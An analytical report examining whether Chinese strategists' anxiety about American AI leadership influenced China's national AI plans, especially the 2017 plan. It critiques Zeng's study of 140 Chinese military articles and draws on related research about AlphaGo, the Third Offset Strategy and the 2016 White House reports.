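# Chinese anxiety about American AI leadership and its effect on China's national AI plans

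## Who the Chinese strategists are and how China makes national AI plans

Chinese military officers, engineers, scholars and officials have long compared their country's work in artificial intelligence (AI) with that of the United States, the other leading power in the field, and many have concluded that China is behind. Over the same years, the Chinese government has issued a series of national AI plans. The best known is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 (the 2017 plan), which set the goal of world leadership by 2030. Scholars disagree about how much the worry about being behind influenced the plans.

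In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Jinghan Zeng (2025) read 140 Chinese articles on the military use of AI. Zeng concluded that American success had become a main source of anxiety for the people who wrote them, that this anxiety had led them to examine China's own shortcomings, and that this self-criticism had sped up ambitious Chinese AI plans. The articles are good evidence of the anxiety and self-criticism but much weaker evidence of the effect on plans, since an officer may publish his concerns without anyone in the State Council, China's cabinet, taking notice.

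In this report, strategic anxiety means an expressed fear that a rival's lead endangers China's security or standing. Interest in American technology is not enough to show anxiety, since a Chinese engineer may write twenty pages on American drones simply because they are useful to learn from.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is among the most capable available at the time, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Export controls are the American rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that both arm. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) applied the idea to American and Chinese chatbots.

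### The strategic community

China's strategic community consists of the officers, defence engineers, policy analysts, academics and officials who write about national power and security. Most of those in Zeng's sample worked at military institutes, universities and companies. They include Hu Xiaofeng, of the National Defence University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), and Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation.

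The civilian strategists overlap with the wider community of scientists and policy advisers. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, singled out the China Academy for Information and Communication Technology, which works under the industry ministry, and an institute at Tsinghua University as especially influential in making AI rules. Some of the scientists also hold political posts. Jiang (2026), in *China's AI development strategy focuses on societal impact and economic growth*, noted that Wang Jian, a well-known AI scholar, sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory assembly.

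China has more than 1,900 think tanks, and few are independent in the Western sense. *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024) sorts them by distance from the state. Official think tanks are units inside party or government bodies, and have the most direct effect on decisions and the least freedom. Semi-official ones belong to universities, academies or industry associations, and choose more of their own research, though a parent institution supervises them. Civil think tanks register as private organisations. They have the least influence and often lack good access to data.

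Experts' influence does not depend only on their closeness to power, though. Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, found that provincial institutes with weak ties to Beijing shaped policy on global economic governance because the leadership was clearly asking for ideas, while well-connected experts can go unheard when it is not. Mokry's cases come from diplomacy, not AI, but they are still a reason not to assume that an article is influential just because a PLA professor wrote it.

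### How expert opinion reaches the leadership

Chinese officials sometimes ask experts for advice. Regulators began to worry about face-swapping videos between 2017 and 2020 and had policy analysts and technical bodies close to government study possible rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Experts also sit on standing committees, including one attached to the science ministry that issued principles for AI governance in 2019.

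A larger and less visible channel is the internal report, a classified paper, normally under 6,000 words, that sets out a problem and proposes a remedy. For *Dig Deep and Reach Wide*, Zhao (2022) interviewed six officials, nine scholars and three university administrators about the system. Before the early 2010s, the system was largely closed to people outside party and government. One scholar told Zhao that she had no idea what an internal report was until 2013. Several members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, have since written comments on her reports.

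A leader may use one of those written comments, or pishi, to ask for more research or to order action. Local party offices now compete for them. The city of Yinchuan drew up a points table under which every department must submit at least 20 items a month, a report that the party's central office accepts earns 25 points, and one that draws a comment from a central leader earns 30. An incentive like this presumably favours subjects that leaders already care about, such as American technology.

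Politburo study sessions are more public and more ceremonial. They take place roughly every six weeks, each with an expert lecture and a speech by Xi Jinping. Only two had dealt with AI by the spring of 2025, one in October 2018 and one in April 2025, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives reasons to doubt that the lectures alarm the leadership into action. Party staff choose the lecturer and work on the text until it fits the leader's priorities. One professor spent over three months preparing, and there can be three rehearsals. The leader mostly uses the sessions to broadcast a view he already holds. The 2018 session came fifteen months after the 2017 plan, so it cannot have prompted it.

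Experts also lecture China's legislators. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018) is a translation of a lecture that Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist, gave in 2018 to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In April 2024 the computer scientist Sun Ninghui told the same body that the United States led in talent, algorithms and computing power, and that export controls on chips were holding China back. The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024) summarises the three options Sun presented: work within American-led systems, build a closed Chinese system, or join an open-source effort with other countries, which he preferred. Senior officials therefore heard an expert's assessment of the American lead and his advice on how to respond, but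 it is harder to establish what they did with that advice.

### Why a published article is not policy

Zeng cautioned that the 140 articles do not represent the military's official stance. They all come from an open academic database, so the study excludes secret and internal papers. Their absence could plausibly skew the evidence in either direction.

Several things push published writing towards alarm. People who choose to write about military AI tend to believe in it, as Zeng conceded. An engineer at a defence company who warns that China must catch up is also, in effect, arguing for work that the company could be contracted to do. Alarming forecasts also get attention. Li (2026), in *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals...*, noted that Chinese commentators responded to that American document within hours, and warned that a system which keeps rewarding the most alarming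 forecast may make the whole discussion more pessimistic.

Censorship, by contrast, gives experts a reason to soften what they publish. Grünberg and Stec describe think-tank researchers working within political red lines, with less and less room for criticism. Zhao's evidence suggests that internal reports are franker because secrecy partly exempts their authors from the censorship rules. An expert who thinks that China is badly behind, and that a particular ministry is to blame, has good reason to say so in a classified paper and publish something milder.

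Mokry dates tighter control over university scholars from 2016, and Zhao describes local party offices pressing academics more urgently for classified reports after 2019. If both are right, published work probably became a poorer guide to what leaders were reading as rivalry with the United States grew. But Sheehan found the debate on AI regulation unusually open as late as 2023, so published work may have lost less of its value as a guide in this field than in diplomacy.

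### The kinds of plan and how they take effect

Several kinds of document are called national AI plans. A State Council plan, such as the one from 2017, sets goals for one field over many years. A State Council opinion instructs ministries and provinces on a single policy. The main example is the August 2025 opinion on AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through industry, science, services and government. Ministries issue action plans, which are narrower and deal more directly with implementation. In May 2016, more than a year before the 2017 plan, three ministries and the party's cyberspace group issued a three-year implementation plan for AI.

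The Five-Year Plan is broader, covering the whole economy and society, with AI as one subject among many. The party's Central Committee makes proposals, the State Council drafts the plan, and the legislature approves an outline. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reported that on 12 March 2026 legislators approved the outline of the 15th plan, for 2026 to 2030, and adopted a law on how such plans are made. According to the official explanation of the draft law, summarised in GMT8 Press' *Legislation clearly outlines how the national development plan is formulated* (2026), every plan must include an analysis of the development environment alongside its targets, policies and engineering projects. That analysis is the obvious place to look for worry about foreign pressure.

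A central government plan does little by itself. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre compared the 2017 plan to a list for Santa Claus, with many wishes and little on how to fulfil them except by spending money. Some phrases were there only to soothe ministries whose consent the drafters needed. Creemers still took the plan seriously, because officials use political capital to draft such a text and funding follows it. In the same brief, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought a science ministry that was losing influence had helped shape the plan, which gave the ministry a new office to promote AI.

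Local governments supplied two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022, according to Williams's *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025). The city of Hefei runs twelve government-backed investment funds for new technologies, and even Moutai, a liquor maker controlled by Guizhou province, has set up funds for semiconductors and biotechnology. The people who run these funds learn from central plans which projects will find favour. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how provincial leaders hurried to show that they agreed with the Politburo after its April 2025 session.

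Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, added up the targets that eleven provinces had set for their core AI industries by 2020 and got 344 billion yuan, against a national target of 150 billion. Shanghai and Sichuan alone would have met the national target. Companies relabelled ordinary products as AI to collect subsidies. Provinces and companies could have done all this without worrying about the American military.

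Zeng's 2020 article partly conflicts with the 2025 one. In 2020 Zeng argued that China made AI plans chiefly for economic growth, and that geopolitics was largely irrelevant to the local governments and firms carrying them out. On this account, the 2017 plan mostly raised existing local schemes to the national level. Fourteen provinces had already announced twenty AI plans in 2015 and 2016. The 2025 article describes the same plan as a swift imitation of American strategy. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the first is mainly about the people who execute plans and the second is about strategists. But they cannot both give the main reason the State Council acted in 2017.

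The bottom-up picture may also no longer be accurate. policycn's *National Development Planning Law* places the new law at the end of an effort, going back to 2013, to take discretion away from ministries and local governments. If that effort has worked, the fears of a few people in Beijing may influence AI plans more in 2026 than they did in 2017.

### Four tests for the influence of American success

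Each later plan faces the same four tests, which concern timing, text, testimony and what would have happened anyway.

Whether an American breakthrough could have prompted a Chinese plan depends on when drafting began. If one lecture can take three months to prepare, a national plan published a few weeks after a breakthrough was almost certainly under way before it, though the drafters may have added a paragraph. Five-Year Plans follow a fixed schedule, so an American event can explain changes in their content but not their existence. Even when drafting began after an American advance, the sequence is weak evidence that the advance prompted the plan, because there is now always a recent American advance.

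The test of text is whether a plan cites the United States or borrows from it. Borrowing can be traced with the method Sheehan used to study regulation, which is to break a finished document into its terms and requirements and find who first proposed each one. Sheehan found that the official phrase "deep synthesis" came from the technology company Tencent, which wanted a more harmless word than "deepfakes". Borrowing from the United States would show emulation, meaning the copying of a rival's ideas or policies because they seem to work, but it would not show fear. Chinese policy analysts also hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, though nobody supposes that they feared the EU.

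Testimony from people who drafted a plan or advised on it is the most direct evidence of motive. It is also the scarcest, because much of the advice is classified. It needs some discounting too, since a ministry that wants a bigger budget has a strong reason to mention the Americans, whether or not they are what worries its officials.

The counterfactual test is whether other motives would have produced the plan without any American success to react to. China had many other motives. Creemers pointed to the rising cost of health care in an ageing country and to traffic in its largest cities. The science ministry also had its own ambitions, and the provinces wanted growth. But a plan that was coming anyway may have come sooner, or been more ambitious, because its drafters were alarmed, so the plan's date, content and ambition each need a separate test. The twenty provincial plans of 2015 and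 2016 make it likely that China would have had some national AI policy before long. They do not explain why the State Council aimed for China to lead the world by 2030, since a larger AI industry would have satisfied the provinces.

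## Chinese military writing about American AI since 1988

### The 140 articles

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* draws all its Chinese texts from one search of the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database. Zeng took every article with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in its title. Because 智能 is also part of the Chinese word for artificial intelligence, the search caught general articles on AI as well as ones on "intelligentized" forces. It returned 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totaling over 800,000 Chinese characters. Zeng read them all, then used the text-analysis program Weiciyun to count words and find those that most often appeared next to "USA".

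Ninety of the articles, or 64 per cent, mention the United States. After Zeng excluded "AI", "intelligent" and "military", which every article uses, "USA" was among the 20 most frequent words in the collection. The articles mention the United States more often than all other countries combined. Russia came second, ahead of Europe (counted as a single entry), Japan, Britain and Israel.

The totals are modest, though. The scale on Zeng's chart of country names stops at 1,000, so the articles, which average about 5,700 characters, name the United States at most seven times each on average. Fifty articles never name it. No year has more than 25 articles, so a few active authors or one special issue could change the shape of the curve.

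### From one article in 1988 to the Third Offset Strategy

Qian Xiaojiang wrote the earliest of the articles, on decision support systems, for a journal of military communications in 1988. These programs help a commander or manager compare options. Qian described how fast the Americans were developing them and said that China should "have some sense of urgency" and begin to study them. Zeng found minimal interest in the subject from then until 2015.

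The United States led in AI throughout that period, but Chinese military authors hardly wrote about it. This complicates any simple claim that American success makes Chinese strategists anxious, because a lead that already existed cannot explain why the writing increased sharply when it did. Zeng argues that a run of American announcements and successes between 2014 and 2016 brought the lead to Chinese attention.

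The earliest was the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's programme to keep its military lead through new technology, including AI and autonomous weapons. US defence secretary Chuck Hagel announced it in November 2014. The name refers to two Cold War efforts to offset Soviet military strengths with technology. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Hagel announces push to boost US military's technological edge*, Hagel warned that the American edge was eroding and promised new systems using robotics, autonomy, miniaturization, big data and 3D printing. The list did not mention AI by name. Hagel also admitted that the Pentagon did not dominate these technologies and would need help from businesses and universities.

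Some Chinese authors saw AI as the core of the Third Offset Strategy and were alarmed by it. Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers expected the next arms race to be a race in intelligence and had released the strategy to widen their lead. Wang warned that "being backward means being under the control of others" and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

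Other early readers were calmer or more sceptical. *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (Wood 2016) collects several of their articles. In November 2014 two air force professors, Wang Peng and Shao Dan, described the strategy as an expansion of existing American policy towards China. They expected it to need a lot of money and political support, and doubted that the Pentagon could keep an edge for long when technology spreads so easily. Ye Jianjun, of a PLA academy of international relations, dismissed it in 2015 as "Cold War thinking". Three researchers at a state aerospace company thought it was mainly about precision weapons and electronic warfare. They thought the Americans had become interested in more intelligent systems partly because Russia had been jamming Ukraine's satellite navigation.

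Zeng cites Wood to support the claim that there was a Chinese consensus on the need to reconsider the country's military strategy. But Wood gave only an initial overview, and the articles it covers agree on little except that the subject is important.

According to *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (Fan, 2017), Chinese writers had published hundreds of papers on the strategy by early 2017 and disagreed widely about its purpose. Some thought it was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race on American terms, and some thought it was a hoax to cover American weaknesses. Others took it at face value, as an attempt to keep a technological lead and protect allies.

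Fan, a retired PLA senior colonel and former chief specialist at the Academy of Military Science, believed that the anxiety was mostly American, because the United States was in relative economic decline while China was growing more confident and Russia was resurgent. Fan acknowledged that China lagged significantly in more than 20 of 33 industrial sectors and was 20 to 30 years behind in semiconductors, commercial aircraft and system software. Yet Fan did not expect a tit-for-tat response. China would develop the defence technologies it most needed, including unmanned systems, and would set its military budget according to the threats it faced and its economic growth.

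Fan wrote the brief in English for a University of California project with US Army funding, and may have wanted to sound reassuring. Still, it shows that a PLA officer could believe China was decades behind the United States in important technologies without sharing Wang Li's conclusion that China had to race.

### AlphaGo and the fear of a permanent lag

The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in early 2016. Tao, Wu and Hu published it the same year in the *Journal of Command and Control*, with support from an army research fund and the National Natural Science Foundation of China. They explained how the program worked and concluded that its success could revolutionise the use of AI in military decisions. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all,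 so AlphaGo had to judge positions and plan ahead. Staff officers want command software, the subject Qian raised in 1988, to do much the same.

Zeng also mistakenly dates AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese player Ke Jie to early 2016. Kania (2017), writing in June 2017 in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, dated the match to May of that year. Lee's defeat is enough to explain the article by Tao, Wu and Hu, but Ke's cannot have prompted anything that Chinese strategists wrote in 2016. Soon after Ke lost, Zhu (2017), in *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, considered what AI meant for the defence industry and the dangers of armed forces using it badly. Zhu directed a strategic studies centre at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, so at least one senior military scholar responded to AlphaGo with both interest in the technology and worries about the technology itself.

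Hu Xiaofeng, the third author of the AlphaGo article, went further in another 2016 paper. In PLA usage, mechanized war depends on modern weapons, informatized war on the networks that connect them, and intelligentized war on AI that shapes weapons, command and decisions. Hu repeated a saying that China had not caught up in mechanization, was desperately catching up in informatization and must not fall behind again in intelligentization. He argued that an army can close a gap in mechanization by replacing its equipment, and can gradually close one in informatization given time and scale. With intelligentization, however, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because war may come before the weaker side has had time to do so.

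Hu's reason would apply to almost any military weakness, since a country short of tanks may also face a war before it can build them. AI is a special case only if the leader's advantage grows over time, for instance because systems in service collect the data that improve them, or is decisive even when small. AlphaGo may have suggested the second possibility, since a Go player who is only slightly weaker still tends to lose the game. In the same passage, Hu warned against being eager for quick success, so he was not calling for a crash programme.

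Some of Hu's colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same technology. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve" (quoted in Bresnick, 2024, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*). The metaphor comes from racing, where a driver can pass the car in front by taking a bend more tightly. *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020) explains that a military can overtake a rival in a similar way whenever science and technology change direction. Dahm expected many such changes in AI. If that is right, a country that misses one opportunity will get another, and the permanent lag Hu described is much less likely.

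Hu's fear and Liu's hope both lead to the advice that China should invest in military AI now, so it matters little for policy which of them is right. A reader could not tell from the advice alone whether it came from anxiety or optimism.

A few authors rejected the urgency. Li Hao and Du Yanbo argued in *Military Digest* in 2022 that their colleagues were overestimating AI. They thought reforms based on a vague understanding of the technology and a lot of imagination would be worse than useless and could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. Zeng found such caution rare among the 140 articles, whose authors overwhelmingly wanted China to act at once.

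### How far the articles show anxiety

The quotations from Wang Li and Hu are good evidence that some Chinese strategists feared the American lead, but the word counts cannot separate fear from interest. For example, the sample includes a 2020 survey by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, *Application progress of artificial intelligence in military confrontation*. According to its abstract, the survey lists how seriously leading countries take military AI, reviews existing applications and proposes ways to combine human and machine intelligence. The abstract contains no warning about the United States.

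The words Zeng found beside "USA" are just as neutral. Common phrases include "American research", "American navy", "the US publishes" and "the US proposes". Zeng's example of a typical sentence comes from Ji and Zhang (2020), who list American strategies, operational concepts and weapons projects without comment. Chinese authors evidently follow American publications closely, which supports Zeng's view of the United States as a model to emulate but does not show that they are afraid.

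Zeng also counted words across all 140 texts together, which gives a few of them a lot of weight. Several are surveys of foreign armed forces, and one compares military AI in the United States and Russia. Articles on these subjects have to mention the United States often. Zeng does not report how many of the mentions come from such articles.

The title search favours enthusiasts for military AI, but it is harder to tell whether it also exaggerates anxiety, because it would miss some alarming titles. The Chinese title that Dahm translates as "The Quiet Rise of an Artificial Intelligence Arms Race" contains 军备 (armaments) rather than the required search term 军事 (military). The search would also miss titles containing "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) unless they included 军事.

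Some authors had funding in mind. CSET researchers found in 2020 that Chinese experts frequently cited the gap with the United States to justify more research and investment. In one article from Bresnick's 2024 study, the vice chairman of China's sensor industry alliance admitted that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones, then called for state funding for the companies that make them. But citing the American lead only makes sense if funders are likely to care about it, so these appeals may still be indirect evidence of anxiety higher up.

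Of the fourteen articles Zeng cites individually, only three were published before 2017: Qian's and the two by Hu and his co-authors. Most of the alarm that Zeng quotes therefore dates from the year of the national AI plan or later. The State Council had by then made AI a national priority, which gave officers and engineers a good reason to write about it, so the plan probably caused some of the rise in articles.

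Hand-coding would deal with the problem of tone. Two readers who did not know an article's author or date would put every passage that names the United States into one of four categories: neutral description, admiration, a proposal to copy something, or fear. They would separately record whether the author thinks China is behind and whether the author gives this as a reason to act. The categories fit passages already in the published studies. Wang Li's warning about falling under the control of others is fear, while Ji and Zhang's list is description. Zhao's (2020) advice that China keep track of foreign militaries and learn from their experience is a proposal to copy. Fan thought China was behind but did not sound afraid.

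The two readers would also have to agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose that each marks 80 per cent of passages as neutral and 20 per cent as fearful. They would agree on 68 per cent by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agreed on 90 per cent, Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, would be (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which is respectable for this kind of judgement. Zeng could then report what share of the articles express fear of the American lead and whether that share rose after November 2014 or after AlphaGo. So far, the count of 90 articles that mention the United States gives only an upper limit on how many express that fear.

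A researcher would need a second set of articles, on another military subject, to tell whether the focus on the United States is specific to AI. If a CNKI search for military drones over the same years also found the United States in about 64 per cent of articles, and named more often than everyone else combined, the AI figures would probably reflect a general habit of studying the world's strongest military. There is some reason to expect this. Wood linked China's modernization goals to the precision warfare that American forces demonstrated in the 1991 Gulf War. Dahm found that PLA writers were fond of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), an American description of how fighters make decisions.

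Drones would be an especially useful comparison because China is a global leader in making cheap ones, as Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) note in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. If Chinese authors mention the United States as often when writing about drones as when writing about AI, counting mentions is a poor way to detect fear of being behind.

The comparison would also help with timing. The PLA began a major reorganisation in 2015, which could have prompted more writing about new technology even without AlphaGo. In that case, articles on drones should have increased about as fast as articles on AI. If only the AI articles increased sharply, Zeng's explanation would be much more plausible. But the Third Offset Strategy also covered unmanned systems, so the comparison would also need a subject that the strategy barely touched, such as military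 medicine.

### Whether PLA authors still think China is behind

In 2020, researchers at CSET read 58 journal articles published from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics to see what each author expected AI to do. The authors worried that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems to attack and leave it less time to respond to a strike. They often worried about particular systems, including the AGM-158C anti-ship missile and software that automatically finds and exploits security flaws.

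The same writers tended to overestimate American military AI, at least compared with what was publicly known. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and forces. CSET likened this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Ji and Zhang's typical sentence has some of these faults. It dates the Third Offset Strategy to 2016, two years late, credits the military with a White House research plan, and includes among the new documents a roadmap for unmanned systems that starts in fiscal year 2009. If writing like this influenced Chinese planners, they were responding partly to American goals that they believed had already been achieved.

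Dahm reached a similar conclusion in 2020 from articles in official military media. The authors he cited all believed that China was well behind the United States in military AI. To show the problem's urgency, they pointed to the Third Offset Strategy or to Russian progress with unmanned systems. American success was the main worry, but two authors in Zeng's sample, Cai and Wei, had written in 2017 that China trailed Israel and Russia as well as the United States in putting AI to practical use.

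In the most detailed of these studies, Bresnick read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and logged the problems described in 59 of them. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16 and civilian academics 12. Most thought the United States was ahead. Money alone will not quickly solve two of the PLA's problems. China has not fought a war for over four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and its exercises are a poor substitute. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy added that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought might be an exaggeration.

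Bresnick described the mood as an "inverse anxiety", since American experts were saying at the time that China had overtaken the United States. This result comes partly from the method. Chinese authors can get into trouble for criticising the PLA, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop some technology as evidence that the author thought China was weak in it. This is a sensible way to read writers who face censorship, but it will sometimes make an ordinary proposal look like an admission of weakness.

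Zeng and Bresnick studied overlapping years in the same database, but Zeng found little caution about AI, whereas many of the writers Bresnick studied doubted that the technology was reliable or controllable enough for war. Most of those Bresnick cited also feared that it would make conflict between major powers more likely. The search terms probably explain much of the difference. Bresnick looked for AI alongside words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and escalation is a routine concern for people who write about deterrence. Li and Du may therefore be less isolated than they appear in Zeng's sample.

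In Zeng's account, Chinese authors wanted to catch up with the United States rather than overtake it, but Bresnick found that they tended to see a chance to overtake the American military if the PLA moved quickly. General Liu had said the same in 2017, so Zeng's account probably understates Chinese ambitions.

The evidence after 2022 is less direct. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 articles from the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, and found high expectations of AI alongside an awareness of malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. The broadest recent review, by Wang and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, covered more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. In these texts, Chinese writers still complained of scarce data and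 inadequate algorithms. They also worried that commanders did not understand AI well enough to use it, a problem they hoped to solve with standard courses, libraries of worked examples and temporary postings to civilian projects.

These are shortcomings against the PLA's own goals, and the RAND researchers did not count how many authors thought China was behind the United States. They found more confidence than the earlier studies would suggest. PLA authors saw AI as a rare historic chance to leapfrog the United States, and were generally confident about China's ability to make humanoid robots. Wang Li had feared in 2017 that the PLA would fall a generation behind, but in 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote that the PLA's strategy aimed to open "a new generational gap" between itself and the armed forces of developed countries.

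Talk of leapfrogging the United States implies that China is still behind, and the PLA's official goal is still to match or surpass the American military by the middle of the century. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions, and no evidence of concrete use. They could not read every journal article in full and sometimes had to rely on abstracts.

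The Taiwanese researchers Chai and Hsieh (2024) judged in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* that China could not reverse its disadvantage in military AI in the short term, partly because of American technology restrictions. This is a rival's assessment and does not show what PLA officers themselves believe. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024, covering technologies from command systems to targeting. These requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants than officers' published complaints, because purchases cost money, but they do little to show whether fear is the motive.

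Chinese authors still treated the United States as the country with the advantage in 2026. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), an associate professor at Peking University, wrote that Washington was speeding up military AI "in order to preserve its advantages on future battlefields". Qi also wrote, without the alarm of Wang Li or Hu, that both countries saw AI as a key factor in the future balance of power.

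Other authors justify military AI on domestic grounds. Sun's (2026) article *强军利器的人工智能技术* (AI technology as a powerful tool for strengthening the military) appeared in a Chinese automation journal, and its full title contains both of Zeng's search terms. In the abstract, Sun justifies military AI by applying Xi Jinping's instructions on AI and manufacturing to the armed forces, and does not mention the United States.

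## AlphaGo, the White House reports and the 2017 national plan

The 2017 plan is usually explained as a response to two foreign events in 2016. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March, and the White House published two reports on AI policy in October. Both came early enough for Chinese planners to respond. Many popular accounts instead cite AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie in May 2017, which came too late to have prompted the drafting.

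### Chinese AI policy before the national plan

The Chinese government was already supporting AI when AlphaGo won. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, traces the approach to February 2006, when the State Council issued a science and technology plan through 2020. The plan came with an estimated 500 billion yuan for research and launched sixteen "megaprojects", large state programmes in fields such as chip manufacturing and nuclear reactors. In May 2015, the Made in China 2025 policy aimed to reduce the country's dependence on foreign high-end manufacturing.

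Two more specific plans appeared within weeks of Lee Sedol's defeat. In April 2016 three ministries issued a plan to make China the world's leading robot manufacturer, with an output of 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020. In May the science ministry and three other agencies issued the three-year "Internet Plus" AI plan, which aimed for an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. Work on both plans had probably begun before the match, since several ministries were unlikely to agree on either text in a few weeks.

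AI was still not a top priority. Another State Council plan from 2016, on emerging industries, ranked it sixth among 69 tasks, below the improvement of radio and television networks. In July 2016, four months after the match, the government announced fifteen new megaprojects to run until 2030. They included quantum communication, cyber security and neuroscience, but not AI. The Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed an AI programme called "AI 2.0", and the government added it as a sixteenth megaproject in February 2017.

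AI therefore rose in priority between July 2016 and February 2017. The White House reports appeared in that period, while AlphaGo's victory came earlier, in March 2016. AlphaGo may still have mattered at least as much, because planners may have needed several months to act on it, and the list of fifteen megaprojects was presumably well advanced by March. If the academy began work on AI 2.0 before the match, neither foreign event can have prompted the proposal, though either could have helped it win funding.

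### The two AlphaGo matches

Go was invented in China, probably more than 2,500 years ago, and scholars in ancient China had to master it as one of four arts. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in four of five games. Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018) reports that more than 280 million people in China watched. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, rose more sharply after the result than at any other time that year. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* reports that Ding later called the match "a watershed moment" because people all over China could see it.

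The AlphaGo match is slightly awkward evidence for Zeng's claim, which is specifically about the United States. AlphaGo's maker, DeepMind, was a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist based in Beijing, wrote that some American observers saw AlphaGo's victories as a triumph for Western technology companies. Allen (2017), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, likewise thought China had learned that it was behind "the West". Still, an official in Beijing might reasonably have counted anything Google owned as American.

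Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, lost to AlphaGo in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in late May 2017. The authorities blocked live video at the last minute, so presumably far fewer Chinese people saw Ke lose than had seen Lee Sedol lose.

By then the government was already preparing its plan. On 27 May, Mozur and Markoff (2017) reported in *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* that experts widely believed China was only a step behind the United States. They also reported that Beijing was about to start a multibillion-dollar AI initiative and that two professors had already advised the government on it. The State Council completed the national plan on 8 July and released it on 20 July.

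DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* describes the plan's drafters as experts from across the bureaucracy, and the English translation of the plan is 28 pages long. Ke's defeat could at most have led to late changes in the text or made ministers more willing to fund the plan.

Kai-Fu Lee nonetheless noted that the plan came less than two months after Ke resigned the last game. Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, made the same point in very similar words. In *China and the US are Racing to Develop AI Weapons*, Johnson (2018) also dated China's "Sputnik moment" to the 2017 match. Mistakes about dates may have made the story more plausible. Ding, like Zeng, puts the Ke match in 2016, which would have given the drafters plenty of time to react to it.

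### The White House reports of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, produced both reports. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), dated 12 October, surveys the field and makes 23 recommendations on subjects from open data to autonomous weapons. Its companion, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), has a covering letter dated 13 October and sets out seven strategies for federally funded research. Later that year the Executive Office of the President published a third report, on automation and jobs.

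The October reports contained little evidence of an overwhelming American lead. The council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and recommended that the government monitor the state of AI in other countries. It also noted that the United States no longer published the most papers on deep learning, the form of machine learning behind most of the recent progress. If anything in the reports was alarming to Chinese officials, it was that the US government now thought AI needed a national strategy.

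The Americans may also have been responding to AlphaGo. The administration announced the subcommittee behind the reports on 3 May 2016, about seven weeks after the match with Lee Sedol, and the research plan lists AlphaGo's victory among the milestones at which AI first surpassed human performance. Officials in both countries were looking at the same advances in machine learning, so some similarity between their documents is to be expected.

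### What the 2017 plan contains

The 2017 plan opens with its reasons for acting, and foreign competition is near the top. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) describes AI as "a new focus of international competition". It says that the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to become more competitive and protect national security, and that China had to seize the initiative. The passage does not name the United States or any other foreign country.

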